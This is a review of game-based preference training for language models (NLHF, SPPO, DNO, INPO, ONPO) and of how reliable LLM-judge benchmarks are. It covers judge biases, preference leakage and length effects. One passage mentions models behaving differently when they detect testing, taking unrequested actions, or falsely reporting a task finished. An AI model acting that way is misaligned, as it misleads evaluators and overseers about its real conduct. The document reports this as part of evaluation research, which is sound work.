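Experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues test whether gains on AlpacaEval carry over to other tasks. They trained the same Llama 3 model in 20 ways, combining four datasets with five training objectives, and measured the change in LC win rate and in MixEval-Hard score. The rank correlation between the two changes is about 0.8. Across different models, both benchmarks correlate at 0.96 or more with Arena, so the agreement is weaker when all the models are versions of one original. They measured LC win rates only for the two versions from each run that scored best on MixEval-Hard, so the correlation could differ for unselected versions.

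A correlation of 0.8 is still fairly high, so a large LC gain is some evidence that a model has improved in other ways. But it is a poor guide to which of two good methods is better. The dataset with the largest gain on MixEval-Hard came third on LC win rate.

Instructions that a program can check sometimes reverse the order completely. The SLHF Follower led its Leader by almost ten points on AlpacaEval and trailed it by almost ten on IFEval. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found another reversal after adding a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt and counting any response over the limit as a loss:

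| Model | Ordinary LC win rate | Win rate with word limits | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 29.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 38.5% | 10.2% |

Which ranking is more useful depends on the purpose. The judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers when length was unrestricted, but Llama would have been the better choice for someone who needed a summary to fit a strict length limit.

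### Remedies and their limits

Newer judges have not made these problems disappear. Preference leakage remained when Li and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.0, and the judges in the 2026 summarisation study by Zarei and colleagues still had a large position bias. These judges are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the biases may have changed since. The available remedies each deal with part of the problem:

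- Judges from several developers can reveal leakage, because a student's advantage should shrink when its teacher is not the judge. They can't reveal a taste that all the judges share. Both the Llama and the Qwen judges, for example, were easily swayed by an assertive tone.
- Asking in both orders removes most position bias, but not a preference for length or style.
- Hidden prompts stop developers from training on the test itself. Tsai and colleagues found 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions word for word in their training data, which is too few to matter much. But hidden prompts did not stop the null model, and they would not stop a developer from training on similar prompts.
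- Varying the opponent makes a ranking less dependent on one model's strengths and weaknesses. If the same judge decides every match, its biases affect all of them.
- Reporting the average length next to the raw and LC win rates lets readers notice when a gain might come from longer answers. It does not tell them how much of the gain does. Word limits in the prompt settle how long an answer should be, but the score then also measures whether the model can count words.
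- Calibration corrects a judge's verdicts using a separate set of examples. Li and colleagues compared a GPT-4 judge with human labels on pairs that included a response from one of its students. They subtracted the rate at which it wrongly rejected the student's response from the rate at which it wrongly preferred it. Calibration reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points, while a prompt designed to reduce the bias left it at 18.3. The best method needs extra data for each judge, and some bias remained.

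Tasks with checkable answers avoid most of these problems. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. But an overall score can still hide a loss on part of a test. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' best model gained 7.7 points on MixEval-Hard overall, while its score on the benchmark's 231 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

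A newer weakness of fixed tests is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Arena gave this as a reason for adding a ranking in 2026 based on conduct during real use, such as whether a model takes actions nobody asked for or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Such failures are easier to verify than whether an answer is pleasant to read, but the ranking covers only the kinds of misconduct Arena has thought to look for. No program can check qualities such as tact or good prose style, so somebody still has to compare the answers.

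## Do models trained this way turn out better?

Game-based training usually raises a model's win rate. However, the experiments often also change the training data, the source of preferences or the loss, which makes it harder to tell whether the game caused the improvement.

### The first experiment

Munos and colleagues compared RLHF with several forms of game-based training on summarising online posts. All the policies started from the same model and trained for 10,000 steps. To compare two policies, PaLM 2 judged about 2,000 pairs of their summaries. In Nash-MD-PG, the opponent is a mixture that includes the starting model, and they varied that model's weight in the mixture.

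| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed starting model) | 14.8% |

The margin of error is about 2.3 points, so only the policies with weights of 0.125 and 0.375 clearly beat RLHF. The policy with a weight between those two did worse than both, which is odd if the weight has a smooth effect. Results probably vary by several points from one training run to another. The 59.8% figure is also the highest among twelve game-trained policies, so some of that policy's lead may be luck.

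Munos and colleagues warn against using the experiment to judge whether NLHF or RLHF is better. NLHF learned from a pairwise model and RLHF from a scalar one, and the quality of those models affects the result. Their stated aim was only to show how to apply NLHF to a language model. PaLM 2 also received the same instructions that they had used to build the pairwise model, which may have favoured the policies trained on that model.

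The experiment is more informative about the choice of opponent, because all the game-trained policies used the same preference model and KL penalty. The policy with a weight of 0.125 won 59.2% of comparisons with the self-play policy and 83.7% of those with the policy trained against the fixed starting model. Training against a changing opponent seems to help, although the policy trained against the fixed model may have lost partly because it was poorly optimised.

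### Scores on AlpacaEval

Researchers then switched to AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The table gives length-controlled (LC) win rates for SPPO, DNO, INPO and ONPO, the optimistic variant.

| Method | Starting model | Source of preferences | Before training | DPO baseline | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | 17.1% | 24.2% (iterative) | 28.5% |
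| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% | 19.5% (fixed dataset) | 22.6% |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on good answers | Pairwise model, 8 billion parameters | 16.0% | 28.5% (iterative) | 42.6% |
| ONPO | Same as INPO | Same as INPO | 16.0% | 28.3% (iterative) | 48.6% |

The scores in the last column cannot be used to rank the four methods, because the training setups also differed. SPPO, for example, reached 38.8% when Wu and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct instead of Mistral, and changing the starting model alone made a difference of ten points. DNO had a much stronger source of preferences than SPPO, but GPT-4 Turbo also wrote some of DNO's training responses and judged the final test. DNO reached 33% in a run with six rounds and about ten times as many prompts.

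INPO and ONPO are easier to compare because they share a starting model and a preference model. Zhang and colleagues reran the older methods when they tested ONPO. INPO scored 44.2%, up from 42.6% in its original paper, and SPPO scored 38.5%, up from 32.8%. SPPO's 5.7-point increase is larger than ONPO's 4.4-point lead over INPO.

ONPO's lead also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard it scored 36.4%, slightly below INPO's 37.0%. With a Mistral starting model, it led by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval and 4.4 on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues link the gains to ONPO's faster theoretical convergence, but a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo does not measure distance from the equilibrium. ONPO also trains on each round's comparisons twice, which could explain some of its advantage.

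### Matched comparisons with iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is the most useful baseline because it also trains on new responses from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues compared it with INPO, using the same starting model and two sources of preferences.

| Source of preferences | AlpacaEval LC: iterative DPO | AlpacaEval LC: INPO | Arena-Hard: iterative DPO | Arena-Hard: INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
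| Bradley–Terry reward model | 28.3% | 37.6% | 24.2% | 34.7% |
| Pairwise preference model | 28.5% | 42.6% | 29.6% | 37.8% |

This is the strongest evidence that a game-based method can beat iterative DPO. Neither method used responses written by a stronger teacher, and both used fresh samples, so those factors cannot explain the difference in results.

Handling cyclic preferences cannot explain most of INPO's lead either. A Bradley–Terry reward model never produces a cycle, yet with one INPO still led by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval, about two thirds of its lead with the pairwise model. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the game has the same solution as reward maximisation, apart from the effect of the KL penalty, so INPO's advantage there probably comes from how its loss guides training or from better-chosen settings.

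Switching to the pairwise model helped INPO more than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval (5.0 points versus 0.2) but less on Arena-Hard (3.1 versus 5.4). If the pairwise model helped by representing cyclic preferences, INPO should have gained more on both. Zhang and colleagues note that pairwise models are also more accurate on a standard test, which would help any method.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) found a similar benefit from a richer scorer. Language models trained with the General Preference Model consistently had higher raw win rates than those trained by the same self-play methods with a Bradley–Terry reward model. These win rates are not adjusted for response length, and because both sides of the comparison use self-play, it does not test whether the game itself helps.

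INPO's loss does not always beat the DPO loss. Without its KL penalty, INPO uses a squared loss with the current policy as the reference, and it still scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval with the pairwise model. Wu and colleagues tested a loss of the same form, iterative IPO, on Mistral. It peaked at 23.8% and fell to 20.1% by the third round, while their iterative DPO peaked at 24.2% and fell to 22.3%. Almost the same loss beat the DPO loss by 13 points in one paper but lost to it in the other. The papers used different starting models, preference models and training settings, any of which could explain the difference.

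SPPO's lead over iterative DPO also depends on who ran the baseline. SPPO was 4.3 points ahead of the best round of iterative DPO that Wu and colleagues ran, but only 2.1 points ahead of a model that the company Snorkel had trained with iterative DPO, using the same starting model, prompts and scorer. The raw win rates were nearly equal, at 31.0% for SPPO and 30.2% for Snorkel's model, which wrote longer responses. SPPO may control length better, but a difference of less than one point on 805 prompts is not evidence that its answers are better.

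Other groups have had mixed results with SPPO. Wu and colleagues saw AlpacaEval scores rise in every round, whereas *S-SPPO* reports that performance often collapses quickly unless the preference estimates are calibrated. With calibration, a Llama 3 8B model reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.5%.

A method that isn't based on a game can score about as well. Tsai and colleagues point to SimPO, a relative of DPO that assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard when trained with SimPO, compared with 38.8% when trained with SPPO.

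### An independent test of DNO

Tsai and colleagues, who worked at the software company Synopsys, ran their re-implementation of DNO in 2024 and published it in 2026. They used GPT-4o as the judge, so their scores are not comparable with those above. The next table gives win rates against GPT-4o. The DPO models learned from a fixed dataset.

| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
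|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| With DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| With one round of DNO | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| With three rounds of DNO | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| With DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |
| With one round of DNO | 9.9% | 10.6% | 2,424 |
| With three rounds of DNO | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
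| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.1% | 18.8% | 1,464 |

DNO clearly raised the win rate of both models under this judge. The trained Llama model also scored above a version nearly nine times its size, but SimPO produced a similar result, so this is not unique to DNO. Responses also got longer, by about 70% for Llama and more than fivefold for Mistral. About 5% of the final Llama model's responses reached or nearly reached the output length limit, and some ended mid-answer.

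DNO's gain over ordinary DPO does not show how much the game itself helps, because the two methods also used different data. DPO learned from the responses in UltraFeedback, many of which came from weaker models of 2023, while DNO used fresh responses and GPT-4o's ratings and answers. Tsai and colleagues suggest a better control, which they did not run, of training DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round and checking whether later rounds add anything. They did run online DPO and SPPO, but both finished below the starting model after little tuning, so the researchers draw no conclusions about either.

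Both models still improved without a proprietary annotator. With Llama 3.1 70B rating the responses, the smaller Llama model kept 62% of its LC gain against GPT-4o. With Mistral Large as the annotator, the Mistral model kept 82%. Against the older GPT-4-0613, the Llama model kept only 45% of its gain, while the Mistral model did as well as it had with GPT-4o's ratings. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's responses in these runs, so the results show only that the rating step can be done without a proprietary model.

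In the ablations on Llama, full DNO had an LC win rate of 43.9%. Removing the teacher's responses lowered this by 6.9 points, and accepting only pairs that the teacher's response won lowered it by 5.9. Removing look-back, the reuse of pairs from earlier rounds, lowered the win rate by 9.9 points compared with a run that began from the same checkpoint.

However, removing the teacher's responses changed the raw win rate by less than one point. Most of the full procedure's advantage over this variant, as over the one in which the teacher always wins, appears only after adjusting for length.

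When the student wrote only one response per prompt, every new training pair compared that response with one from the teacher, GPT-4o. This version had an LC win rate of 44.9%, slightly above the full procedure. The version without the teacher's responses, which learned only from comparisons among the student's own answers, reached 37.0%. On this measure, the teacher contributed more than self-play. On raw win rate, however, the version without the teacher's responses scored higher, at 40.9% compared with 39.7%.

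The amount of preference data had little effect. Raising the required rating gap from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate only moved from 36.6% to 38.1%. The win rates for all five gaps were within 2.4 points of each other.

Every result comes from a single training run, and variation between runs could be large. DNO with five samples and a two-point rating gap scored 45.3% in the main experiment, 43.9% in the ablations and 37.7% in the experiment on rating gaps. These runs used different training setups, and the last had a limit on training steps, which could also explain the differences. Still, the 7.6-point spread is similar in size to the effects in the ablations.

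Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher, annotator and judge as well as an opponent, so preference leakage may have inflated the gains. Changing the opponent to GPT-4-0613 does not remove this problem, because GPT-4o still judges the responses. The study also had no human raters.

### Successful optimisation

Zhang and Ranganath tested directly whether the choice of objective matters. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, under 72 combinations of dataset, payoff, KL penalty and method of estimating preferences. The payoffs included the ordinary win probability, its logarithm and its log-odds. The same trained judge relabelled the preference data and measured each policy's win rate against the starting model, so its preferences were the true ones for the experiment and some runs could use them directly.

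Win rates ranged from about 34% to 70%, and no payoff was consistently best. Access to the true preference function did not reliably help either. Training loss predicted the final win rate well (p ≈ 0.00008). The p-values for the KL penalty, the estimation method and the comparisons between payoffs were all above 0.13.

Some results are hard to explain unless optimisation failed. A weaker KL penalty should let the policy reach a higher win rate, but with one payoff the win rate was 69% at the weakest penalty, 42% and 49% at the next two, and 69% at the strongest. Zhang and Ranganath recommend repeating training with several random seeds.

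The link between loss and win rate is partly built in, because every objective in the experiment is itself a form of win rate. A weak result for the other factors doesn't prove that those factors have no effect. The opponent was always the starting model, so the experiment did not include a Nash game, which could be harder to optimise because the opponent changes during training.

In the DNO experiments, the two learning rates that Tsai and colleagues tried gave win rates 5 to 10 points apart, as large a gap as DNO's lead over ordinary DPO. A new method can therefore appear better because its developers put more effort into tuning it than into tuning the baseline.

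Training on fresh responses may also account for a large part of the gain. Tsai and colleagues cite two studies in which training on a model's recent responses worked better than training on a fixed dataset. In one of them, refreshing the responses every few updates worked as well as refreshing them continuously. Iterative DPO also uses fresh responses, so this benefit does not require an equilibrium.

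### Mathematics and factual questions

The next table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Neither test needs a model judge. Rosset and colleagues did not compare DNO with an iterative DPO baseline.

| Method and starting model | GSM8K before and after | GSM8K with iterative DPO | TruthfulQA before and after | TruthfulQA with iterative DPO |
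|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral 7B | 41.9 → 42.7 | 32.3 | 66.9 → 70.0 | 67.9 |
| DNO, Orca-2.5 | 63.5 → 54.2 | – | 48.9 → 60.6 | – |
| INPO, Llama 3 8B | 73.4 → 80.8 | 81.3 | 53.4 → 64.9 | 60.7 |
| ONPO, Mistral 7B | 49.5 → 47.8 | 45.7 | 59.7 → 65.5 | 64.0 |

DNO's mathematics score fell by more than nine points while its AlpacaEval score doubled. INPO's mathematics score rose by seven points, but iterative DPO did just as well from the same starting model. SPPO avoided the large drop that Wu and colleagues saw with iterative DPO. The changes for SPPO and ONPO are small enough to be due to chance.

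TruthfulQA scores rose with every method. The game-based methods gained 1.5 to 4.2 points more than iterative DPO in each matched comparison, though Snorkel's iterative DPO model scored 70.9, slightly higher than SPPO. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. INPO, SPPO and iterative DPO all scored 63.1, compared with 62.4 before training.

INPO also did better on IFEval, scoring 41.6, compared with 37.3 for iterative DPO and 35.2 for the starting model. This is encouraging because IFEval scores don't depend on a judge's preferences, but the test has only about 540 prompts, so the four-point lead over iterative DPO could still be due to chance.

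### Use by AI companies

Most of the team that introduced NLHF worked at Google DeepMind, and INPO's lead author developed it during an internship at Tencent AI Lab. But these papers describe research on small models and are not evidence that either company has trained a released assistant this way.

The name of a training method may not show whether it is based on a game either, because a company that used the practical version of DNO could accurately call it iterative DPO.
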